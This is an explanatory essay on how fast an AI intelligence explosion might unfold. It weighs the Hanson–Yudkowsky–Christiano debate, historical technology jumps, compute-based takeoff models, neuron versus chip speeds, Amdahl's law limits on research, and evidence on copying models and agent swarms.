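In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that capability comes from many accumulated parts, such as tools, methods and knowledge, which firms across the economy develop, sell and copy. He saw a human-level AI as one more contributor, and rejected the idea that a single project would pull away from everyone else. Yudkowsky later summarized Hanson's position as the belief that no single agent makes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and that human-level AI won't change this, though he warned that Hanson hadn't confirmed the summary.

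Hanson's alternative is gradual but still fast. Yudkowsky notes that in 1998 Hanson predicted the world economy would come to double in a month to a year, instead of about every 15 years.

Yudkowsky objected that economic history is a bad guide here. People have benefited from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent. He also complained that everyone picks a different precedent. Hanson compared the arrival of AI to the arrival of agriculture, Ray Kurzweil to the steady improvement of computer chips, and one online critic to failed prophecies of a new world. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the comparison with chimpanzees.

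Christiano bases his case for gradual change more on economic incentives than on precedent. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already worth a fortune. If a company could take over the world with an AI that cost a certain sum, then six months earlier someone could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed the world. He expected investment to become so large that few major advances would still be possible at low cost, because it is easier to surprise everyone in a field where nobody has spent much.

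Yudkowsky countered that near misses often earn nothing. He knew of no company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its value, and no cryptocurrency that did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin. Steven Byrnes adds a more general objection in *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*. Believers in a smooth takeoff can say that people will exploit any one powerful ingredient early and then be limited by something else, but this can't hold for every ingredient. At least one limit must be slow to remove, and they should be able to name it. Chips and experiments are the obvious candidates.

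Events since the exchange have gone largely as Christiano described. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a substantial gain in programming speed long before any takeoff. Coding assistants have improved this way, and Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led about a quarter of its AI research, under human supervision. This counts against the idea that AI would contribute almost nothing to research until it could do all of it, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who never ruled out useful earlier systems.

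### How often other technologies have jumped

Both sides appeal to the history of technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, tried to check that history systematically in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It looked for inventions that might have caused abrupt progress, found historical data for each, and measured how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance came. For example, if a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, it would take 100 years to reach 800. If an invention takes it there in five, the advance came 95 years early.

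The group counted every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it. Of the 38 trends, 20 contained jumps, 88 in total. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and ten events caused all of them. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

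The group chose trends because they looked likely to jump, so these counts overstate how common jumps are in general. But ten years is a very high bar for AI. Algorithmic efficiency has been doubling about every nine months, so an algorithm would have to be roughly 10,000 times as efficient as its predecessors to count. A jump of three years would not be counted, but it could still put one company far ahead of its rivals.

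The causes of the jumps are more informative than their number. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could set a transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles, so the record jumped suddenly. Similarly, AI could improve steadily at most parts of research, then begin to complete whole projects alone when it acquires the last missing skill.

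The most famous jump came with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. They used a newly discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material to work, which is close to what Yudkowsky has in mind for AI.

Christiano can also claim support from where the jumps occurred. They were most common in individual features of products, such as the size of ships, with an average of 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for all the others. Grace found fewer jumps in measures closer to the purpose of the work, which people presumably try harder to improve. She also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump, though she presents this as a quick observation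 that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Taking over the work one task at a time

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaces the single threshold with thousands of small ones. His model measures progress in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In the model, each task in the economy, including each task in AI and chip research, has a level of effective compute at which AI can take it over. AI takes over the easier tasks first, which speeds up research and raises effective compute, bringing the next tasks within reach. The tasks that people still do limit this speedup, because extra work on automated tasks only partly makes up for a shortage of work on the others.

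Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, which would take nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold every year. In his simulations, rising investment and automation cut the median to about three years, which implies average growth of more than twentyfold a year. He gave a probability of about 25% that the transition would take less than one year and 80% that it would take less than ten.

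This interval ends roughly where takeoff begins, since AI that can do every cognitive task is already at the human level. Davidson thought the step to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, because by then AI would be doing all the research. His answer depends heavily on the 10,000-fold gap, which is an informed guess. He also assumes that with enough effective compute, AI will eventually be able to do every task. If one essential task needed a new idea, people would still be doing that task long after AI had taken over the rest.

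Economic statistics may give little warning of such a process. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point, and a reply to it, evidently by Christiano, provides a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. The table takes human output as a constant 100:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
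| AI output | 1.2 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 100 | 300 |
| Total output | 101.2 | 103.7 | 111.1 | 133.3 | 200 | 400 |
| Growth in the year | | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

In the model, AI output grows at a constant rate, with no change when it equals human output in the fourth year. Yet the growth rate of the whole economy rises from 2% to 100% a year within five years. This case lies almost exactly on the boundary of Christiano's four-year test, since total output nearly doubles over the first four years and then doubles again in one. In his reply, Christiano raises his probability of failing that test, which is how he defines a fast takeoff, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He also lists reasons why real growth would be slower than in the model, such as the time it takes to build computers.

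Gradual automation thus removes the single moment at which everything changes, but the whole transition can still take only a few years. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* gives an illustrative series in which the world economy completes a ten-year doubling in 2035 and a five-year doubling in 2040, and is doubling every six months by the middle of 2043. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he imagines AI doubling the speed of the entire field of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, the process would have to stop within about a year of the first doubling, however gradually it had begun.

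## How much faster electronic signals are than nerve signals, and what that gains

The intervals between doublings can keep shrinking only if the work done in them keeps getting faster. An old reason to expect this is that electronic signals are millions of times as fast as nerve signals. The comparison is physically correct, but it is a poor guide to how fast a machine would think and a worse one to how soon it would finish a research project.

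### Neurons and processors

A neuron signals other neurons by firing, or sending a short electrical pulse down a fibre called the axon. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom compares a neuron's peak rate of about 200 firings a second with a modern processor's 2 billion cycles a second. A cycle is the tick that paces a processor's smallest steps. On these figures, the processor is ten million times as fast. He also compares the fastest axons, which carry signals at 120 metres a second, with light, which can carry signals between processors at 300 million metres a second, or 2.5 million times as fast.

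Some neurons can fire much faster than Bostrom's figure, but most are far slower. A neuron needs one to three milliseconds to recover after each pulse, according to *Towards Generalizing the Information Theory for Neural Communication*. Charging the cell's membrane takes another 0.2 milliseconds, so a neuron could fire at most about 300 to 800 times a second. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* reports recordings from an especially fast type of cell in slices of brain tissue. Human cells averaged up to 338 firings a second and briefly reached 453, while monkey cells reached 611. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites some researchers' assumption that neurons average five firings a second, and an estimate that the energy supply of the primate neocortex, the brain's outer layer, can sustain only 0.16.

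Signals also travel more slowly inside the brain than in the body's fastest nerves. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* cites speeds of up to 27 metres a second in monkeys and suggests the thickest human fibres may reach about 30. In *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus*, researchers stimulated one part of the cortex during brain surgery, timed the response in other parts, and estimated a speed of 13 metres a second. This estimate is rough because distance explained less than 5% of the variation in timing. Bostrom's figure for computers is generous too, since their signals typically travel at about 200 million metres a second.

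| Comparison | Brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of operation, Bostrom's figures | 200 per second | 2 billion per second | 10 million |
| Rate of the fastest human cells in the slices | 453 per second | 2 billion per second | 4.4 million |
| Rate of an average neuron, as some researchers assume | 5 per second | 2 billion per second | 400 million |
| Signal speed, Bostrom's figures | 120 m/s | 300 million m/s | 2.5 million |
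| Signal speed inside the brain and inside a computer | 30 m/s | 200 million m/s | 6.7 million |

Whichever figures are used, electronic signals travel at least millions of times faster than nerve signals. Faster signals also allow a larger machine. At 30 metres a second, a signal can cross a system and return within ten milliseconds only if the system is no more than 15 centimetres across, about the length of the longest fibres in the human cortex. At the speed of light, the system could be 1,500 kilometres across, and Bostrom compares such a machine to a dwarf planet.

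### A speed superintelligence

Bostrom used these ratios to support the idea of a speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to his book, contrasts it with a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence, which can do things that people in practice can't. To a mind a thousand times as fast as ours, a one-day wait would feel like almost three years. Bostrom suggested that such a mind might cope with the slowness of the world by being very small or by living in a virtual environment.

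Hall calculated in 2007 that a human-level AI running at a thousand times human speed could read an average book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Loosemore and Goertzel thought that replacing nerve signals with electronic ones would be enough to provide this speedup, and called the estimate conservative. In their example, an AI starts the day with high-school physics and discovers relativity by the end of it. The arithmetic is a little off, since Einstein took about nine years to get from school to his first paper on relativity, which would be more than three days at that speed, though that would be almost as remarkable.

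Speed can't replace every kind of ability. Hall says that chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they try. He also asks whether a sped-up AI of average human intelligence would simply get a lot of work done, while one as capable as a top scientist would improve itself. Yudkowsky doesn't count sped-up humans as superintelligences, and points out that fast neurons are not what made humans the dominant species. The recordings from brain slices support this last point, since the monkeys' neurons fired faster than ours.

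### Why a machine would not think millions of times as fast

In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom writes that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, which was a fair judgement in 2014. He didn't claim that an electronic brain would think two million times as fast as a biological one.

The brain makes up for slow parts by using a great many of them at once. According to a rule of thumb in neuroscience, the hundred-step rule, anything a person does within a second can take at most about a hundred steps in sequence, because neurons can't fire much more often than that. But each step can involve billions of neurons. Suppose the brain has 100 trillion connections and each carries five signals a second, for a total of 500 trillion events a second. A processor that handled one event per cycle would need 250,000 seconds, or nearly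 three days, to get through one second of brain activity, even though its parts are ten million times as fast as neurons.

One event in the brain may also take many machine operations to reproduce, because the effect of a signal depends on its timing and on the state of the cell that receives it. At a thousand operations per event, that single second would take the processor eight years. An AI doesn't have to imitate neurons and may reach the same result with far fewer operations, but then the ratio between neuron and transistor speeds is no longer relevant to how fast it runs.

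AI chips solve the problem as the brain does, by doing hundreds of thousands of simple operations in every cycle. Doing so many creates a further delay, because the chip has to fetch the numbers it works on. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has to use most or all of its active weights to produce each one. Suppose it has 100 billion active weights, each taking up one byte, and the chip's memory can deliver 5 trillion bytes a second. Fetching the weights takes a fiftieth of a second, so the model can write at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. Dividing the weights among eight chips would raise the limit to 400 tokens a second if the chips didn't also have to spend time exchanging results.

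### How fast current models are

A system's speed depends on how many steps it can take one after another in a second. For a language model, this can be estimated roughly from its number of layers and how many tokens it produces per second. Each layer works on the output of the one before, and when the last layer has produced a token, the model starts again at the first layer to produce the next. GPT-3, whose design OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers. Companies no longer reveal this number for most of their leading models. Commercial services typically deliver a few dozen to a few hundred tokens a second.

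A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second goes through 10,000 layers a second. If each layer involves about ten steps that must run one after another, the model takes 100,000 such steps a second, compared with about 100 for the brain. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second therefore spends 20,000 cycles on each step, and the ten-millionfold advantage shrinks to a thousandfold.

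Measured in words, the advantage is smaller again. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the model writes 4,500 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240, so the model writes 30 times as fast as a person talks and 19 times as fast as a person reads. It reads much faster than it writes, because all the words of a document are available at once and the chips can process them in parallel. Its reading speed is close to that of Hall's AI, which reads a book in a second, although he also required full comprehension.

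Comparing how fast people and machines produce words overstates the machine's speed advantage, because people think far more than they say. *machine learning futures 6* (2016) describes human intelligence as having a high ratio of computing to communicating, which leaves each person with a backlog of unshared conclusions. A computer can pass on its results almost as fast as it produces them. A researcher who says nothing for an hour may have done a lot of work, whereas a language model does much of its reasoning by writing it out.

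A fairer test is how long each takes to solve the same problem. If a problem takes a researcher an hour and the model 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the model finishes in 100 seconds and is 36 times as fast. If the model needs 360,000 tokens, it also takes an hour. Its speed depends on how many tokens it needs as well as on the chips. Yudkowsky expected the first human-level AIs to use far more steps in sequence than necessary, so better algorithms could make them think much faster on the same hardware.

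### Heat and the end of rising clock speeds

New chips no longer bring much gain in serial speed, the rate at which a chip carries out steps one after another. Hall derived his thousandfold speed from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He assumed that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on equally expensive machines. That requires a doubling every year. At the often-quoted pace of one every 18 months, the gain over ten years is only a hundredfold. Extra transistors also let a chip do more things at once, which doesn't speed up a series of steps that each depend on the last. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that new chip factories had hardly raised serial speed since 2004, and leading AI chips still run at around 2 billion cycles a second.

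The main reason is heat. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is proportional to the clock speed multiplied by the square of the voltage, and faster switching generally takes a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, doubling the speed takes eight times the power, while adding a second processor at the old speed takes only twice the power. Until the early 2000s, each generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, so engineers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. Then the current that leaks through very small transistors kept engineers from lowering the voltage much further, and they began to add processors instead.

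Communication takes up 80% of the energy that the human cortex uses, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. In chips, too, moving data often uses more energy than doing the arithmetic.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a signal takes about five milliseconds to cross it. An electronic copy that ran a thousand times as fast, with the same energy per signal, would use 20 kilowatts. Its signals would have five microseconds to cross it, enough to travel a kilometre. A large computer could supply that much power and fit within that distance, so Loosemore and Goertzel are right that the speed of light would not prevent a thousandfold gain. At a million times the brain's speed, the copy would use 20 megawatts and could be no more than about a metre across. Nobody knows how to cool such a machine, so it would have to use far less energy per signal than the brain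 does.

Yudkowsky once expected Moore's law to drive the intelligence explosion. By 2013 he no longer thought hardware speed would be a key factor as the explosion went on, and he expected more from algorithms and from running AI on more of the existing machines. The economics of language models also favor running more copies over running one copy faster. Once a chip has fetched a weight from memory, it can use that weight for many conversations at once, so a hundred AI workers at ordinary speed cost much less than one worker at a hundred times the speed.

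### One fast researcher or many ordinary ones

One researcher working ten times as fast would usually achieve more than ten working at normal speed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. The faster person would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

The same holds for larger projects. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of work, and its longest chain of tasks that depend on one another takes 200 hours. Ten researchers, or even ten thousand, can't finish it in less than 200 hours. One researcher who works ten times as fast can finish it in 100 hours, without having to explain anything to colleagues. A group brings a variety of knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

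Yudkowsky argues that much of technological progress took time because discoveries had to happen in order. Engineers could not have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and no one could have invented the transistor before people understood electricity. He thinks this time is most of what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh.

Yudkowsky offers the chip maker Intel as evidence. It spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, though not easily. That it didn't suggests to him that it expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones. But Intel could equally have held back because the extra researchers would have been less able, or because their results wouldn't have covered their salaries. Yudkowsky also records a comment from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, that Intel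 may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. The general point holds without this example, since some research tasks obviously have to follow others.

### What remains when thinking takes no time

In Thorstad's example, the part of the computer program that stayed slow limited the speed of the whole program. Waiting limits a research project in the same way. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and the formula named after him takes only a few steps to derive.

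Let the project originally take one unit of time, of which a share p goes into thinking and the rest, 1 − p, into waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people. If the thinking becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s. The waiting still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and dividing the old time by the new one gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p). If thinking takes 90% of a project's time, this limit is ten:

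| Speed of thinking compared with a person | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 9.9999 times |

On such a project, a thinker a hundred times as fast as a person already gets more than nine tenths of the possible gain, so it hardly matters whether electronics speeds up thought a hundredfold or a millionfold. The share of time spent waiting matters much more. For research as a whole to go a thousand times as fast, waiting would have to make up less than a thousandth of the original time. *Superintelligence 6* reports that the technology writer Kevin Kelly made this objection to a fast takeoff.

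Waiting can also change the shape of growth. When Yudkowsky was seventeen, he used to ask what would happen if computing speeds double every 18 months and computers then do the research. Suppose each generation of chips doubles the speed of the researchers who design the next one. The table gives the months that each generation takes, first if the work consists entirely of thinking, then if six of the original 18 months go into building and testing:

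| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thinking | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Six months of waiting | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.8 |

The first row shows singular growth, which would reach infinity after three years. In the second, the time per generation never falls below six months, so growth settles into doubling about twice a year. That is still very fast, three times the original pace, but it no longer accelerates.

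The share of research time spent waiting varies greatly by field. Mathematicians need little besides time to think, while particle physicists wait years for an accelerator. Yudkowsky writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. He also notes that most laboratories close overnight, which he takes as a sign that researchers' brains limit progress there more than equipment does. But if a laboratory is open eight hours a day and its instruments are busy throughout, researchers who never slept could use them only three times as much. So there is some room for faster work, but it remains unclear whether there is room for a thousandfold increase. AI companies run their chips day and night, so their research looks more like astronomy than like work in an ordinary laboratory.

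### Whether a fast thinker could wait less

A fast thinker could redesign the project, which Amdahl's formula treats as fixed. In a project of 90 days' thinking and 10 days' waiting, an AI a thousand times as fast as a person would finish the thinking in about two hours. During the 10 days of waiting it could do as much thinking as a person does in 27 years, and it might use some of that time to work out which experiments are unnecessary. If that halved the waiting, the project would take about 5 days, compared with 100 for a person. To finish in one day, the AI would have to eliminate more than nine tenths of the waiting.

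Loosemore and Goertzel expected savings of this kind. They suggested that an AI might get the same information from a clever experiment on a tiny scale instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. Yudkowsky also argues that nobody gains much from faster instruments while slow human brains limit the pace of research, so we can't infer from present equipment how fast it could be. Once equipment is what holds research back, he expects people to invest in improving it.

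He also gives the main reply to his own argument, which is that building new instruments takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. This delay could hold back an intelligence explosion much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. But he suggests that a fast AI would resemble a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access" and would look for the quickest way to get better tools. For example, he wrote in 2013 that if an AI could work out by thought alone how proteins fold, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon.

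There is now evidence on part of this. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements do, and it has saved biologists a great deal of time. This has not led to molecular nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky had in mind a general intelligence, which might do far more with such predictions than AlphaFold can. Still, AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so even its success depended on many slow experiments.

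An AI could save more time in AI research than in most laboratory sciences, because AI experiments are computations. It could write faster code for them, stop unpromising ones early, or test ideas on smaller models. It would still need chips to run them, and when an experiment is spread across a large network of computers, delays between the machines would limit its speed.

Training the new model is the hardest delay to avoid. Suppose a company needs six months per generation, two of them for the final training run. Even if everything else took no time, it could produce only three generations in the time that one takes now. If its algorithms became twice as efficient, the company could reach the same capability in one month of training instead of two. But companies generally want the best model they can get, and so far they have mostly used such gains to train more capable models rather than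 to finish sooner.

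## Copies of an AI and networks of computers

A company can get more research out of an AI by running thousands of copies at once, without speeding up any of them. The chips used to train a model are enough to run a very large number of copies. But ten thousand copies might not do the work of ten thousand researchers, because they tend to have the same ideas and must keep one another informed.

### What software can do that a brain cannot

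A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. If it has a trillion weights of one byte each, a connection that carries 100 billion bits a second can copy it in 80 seconds. Each new human researcher has to learn from the beginning, which takes more than twenty years. Salamon (2011) listed copying among four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI.

A model's operators can also pause a copy halfway through a problem, save its state and resume it a week later. Or they can start ten copies from that state and have each try a different approach. All ten would remember doing the first half of the work, which isn't possible for ten people.

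Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that digital models can share what they learn more easily than people can because of their hardware. What a brain learns works only with that brain's own cells, so the knowledge is lost when the person dies unless someone else has slowly learned to imitate them. A digital model's weights work on any suitable chip, so thousands of identical copies can each study a different dataset and pool what they learn. Each copy calculates how much to raise or lower every weight to do better on its own data, and all the copies then apply the average change. If three copies would change one weight by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, all three change it by +0.02 and remain identical.

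In an interview excerpt, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*). Human communication carries about 39 to 60 bits a second, according to the blog post *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* At that rate, one person would have to talk nonstop for 500 to 800 years to pass on a trillion bits.

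This comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because a trillion bits of adjustments to weights are not a trillion bits of insight. The averaging also happens during training. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so copies working together on a research project have to communicate in writing, much as people do. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, chosen from a vocabulary of about 130,000, can convey at most 1,700 bits a second. That is roughly 30 to 40 times the human rate, but far less than a trillion bits.

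Developers can later train the model on what its copies learned while working. But averaging the weights of two networks usually ruins the abilities of both if the networks started from different weights or have drifted far apart, because they may store the same skill in different places.

### How many researchers the chips could replace

AI companies rarely publish the size and length of their largest training runs, so the following estimate uses round numbers that are plausible for a leading model in 2026. All of them are assumptions:

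| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Computation in the training run | 3 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Length of the run | 100 days |
| Weights the model uses for each token | 500 billion |
| Operations needed to write one token | 1 trillion (two per weight) |
| Efficiency of the chips when running the model, compared with training it | One tenth |
| Writing speed of each copy | 100 tokens a second |

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second during training. At a trillion operations per token, they could write 35 million tokens a second. But chips running a model lose much of their capacity while they fetch weights, and if they lose nine tenths of it, as assumed, they can write 3.5 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 35,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each.

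To convert the number of copies into an equivalent number of human researchers, we need to know how many tokens an AI uses to do an hour of a researcher's work. This is the weakest part of the estimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the blog Noahpinion, says that today's AIs work at about ten times human speed, and that an automated researcher who never slept would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human one. At ten times human speed, a copy that writes 100 tokens a second would do an hour of human work in six minutes, using 36,000 tokens.

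It could easily need far more. The physics paper *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that teams of five AI agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools, used 173 to 271 million tokens on one research problem. A physicist might have needed a month for the same work, though that is only a guess. In that case, the agents used more than a million tokens for each hour the physicist would have worked.

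The next table shows how much this matters, assuming that people work 40 hours a week and the chips run all week. The last column uses the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the software company Arcade.dev gives as $30 per million tokens written. Tokens that the model reads cost extra.

| Tokens per hour of human work | Researchers the chips could replace | Cost of that hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 million | $0.30 |
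| 36,000 (Patel's speed) | 1.5 million | $1.08 |
| 100,000 | 530,000 | $3 |
| 1 million | 53,000 | $30 |
| 10 million | 5,300 | $300 |

The estimate ranges from five thousand researchers to five million. Chan and colleagues write that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today and that automation could add the equivalent of millions, which fits the first two rows. In the last row, the chips would do little more than double the present workforce, and each AI researcher would cost about as much per hour as a well-paid human one.

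Some forecasts are higher. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts many millions of copies, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, which introduces the lectures of Christiano (2026), mentions billions of agents. A billion copies would need almost 30,000 times the capacity in this example. Companies own many more chips than they use for any single training run, but to run a billion copies soon, they would also need to generate each token with much less compute.

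Tokens keep getting cheaper, which makes copying part of the feedback loop. If the AI researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and the company doesn't have to hire, teach or house anyone. But this estimate uses all the chips to run researchers, and AI research also needs chips for experiments.

### Hardware overhang

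A hardware overhang exists when there are enough chips to run many copies of a human-level AI before anyone has written the software for it. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common argument that once computing power became cheap, it would lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades. They considered what would happen if the software took longer. Chips would keep getting better and more plentiful, so when the software was finally complete, it could run on all of them at once.

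Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that an early takeoff would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. If the software is ready as soon as a single machine can barely run it, progress has to wait for more machines. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the stock of AI chips would multiply about 390 times in five years, so if the software arrived five years later, there would be enough chips to run about 390 copies instead of one. Salamon argued that if hardware is ahead of software, the first human-level AIs may also run much faster than people from the start.

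The argument has less force now that companies find better software largely by training on more chips. Progress then uses up new hardware about as fast as it arrives, so nobody has a large stock of idle machines. Loosemore and Goertzel guessed in 2011 that if each copy needed its own supercomputer, even an all-out effort would add only hundreds of copies, not a million, in the first two years or so.

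But machine learning creates its own overhang, because training one of today's models takes a supercomputer, while running a copy takes only a tiny part of one. In the example above, the company could run 35,000 copies on the day training ends, though it would have to take those chips away from other uses. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price, 3.5 million tokens a second would sell for $9 million a day, if there were enough customers. A company that expected an intelligence explosion might consider that a small sum to give up.

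### What more agents add

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Such groups are now called swarms, and some writers see them as the most likely form of superintelligence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) predicts that intelligence will grow through the organisation of many agents, and calls the idea of a single titanic mind almost certainly wrong.

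Naam disagrees in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, an essay from autumn 2026. He accepts that more agents get more work done in a given time, but argues that they add little to the difficulty of the problems a group can solve. He points out that models predicting an intelligence explosion make generous assumptions about how much extra research effort achieves. In one by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research effort makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam judges that the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns at best, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds at most the same fixed amount to the result.

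Part of the reason is statistical. The simplest way to use many copies is to have each attempt the same problem alone and keep the best answer. Suppose the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best of ten attempts will score about 65, the best of 100 about 75, the best of 1,000 about 82 and the best of a million about 99. Going from 1,000 copies to a million therefore raises the best score by about as much as going from one copy to ten.

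*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same flattening in practice in a controlled study. Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which ranged from writing fast code for chips to proving theorems, and a program scored every attempt. Fifty independent agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

Agents that shared their findings on a forum did better than agents working independently. On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52 on average, the best of ten independent agents 69, and a team of ten 79. Larger teams did better still, up to a point, and on the same task both teams of 50 reached the maximum score. But in all four tasks on which Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored below a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%.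 Ten small teams may try several approaches, while a big team tends to settle on one.

Communication also takes up more of each agent's time as a team grows. If each of 10,000 agents posts a hundred tokens an hour, an agent that reads everything must read a million tokens an hour, which would fill the memory of most current models. Agents can read selectively or work under managers, but then somebody has to decide what information each agent needs. Wang and colleagues found that teams of ten did worse when one agent assigned the work. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, nevertheless uses planner agents to divide up large projects. When it had agents rebuild the database program SQLite, its new swarm reached 80% on the company's measure in four hours, while an older design became so disorganized that Cursor had to pause it before the second hour.

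### Faster results or harder problems

Much of the evidence supports Naam's view that adding more copies mainly makes work faster. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes tests that Anthropic ran with its model Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of smaller groups, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time. In the physics study, groups of 18 and 48 agents reached better final results in less time, but used several times as many tokens.

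Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" for the Navier–Stokes result. He credited the underlying model and said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried this because the experiment would have been too expensive.

Other results count against a strict division between speed and ability. Understanding AI reports that researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found one task that only a team completed, even though single agents had ample time. In the study by Wang and colleagues, teamwork helped most on the tasks that were hardest for single agents. On a difficult mathematical proof, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 55.

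Studies that give a team and a single agent the same budget often find that the team does no better. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team only matched the single agent's 73.9% success rate, even with two to three times the computation. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams beat single agents at programming, with the largest gains on easier tasks, but cost more and took longer.

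*PACE* (2026) traces some of the disagreement to the kind of task and how researchers match budgets. In one set of tests it examines, models that debated a question beat a single model by about eight percentage points when the budget was only 100 reasoning tokens, too few for either approach to finish. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single model led by two or three points.

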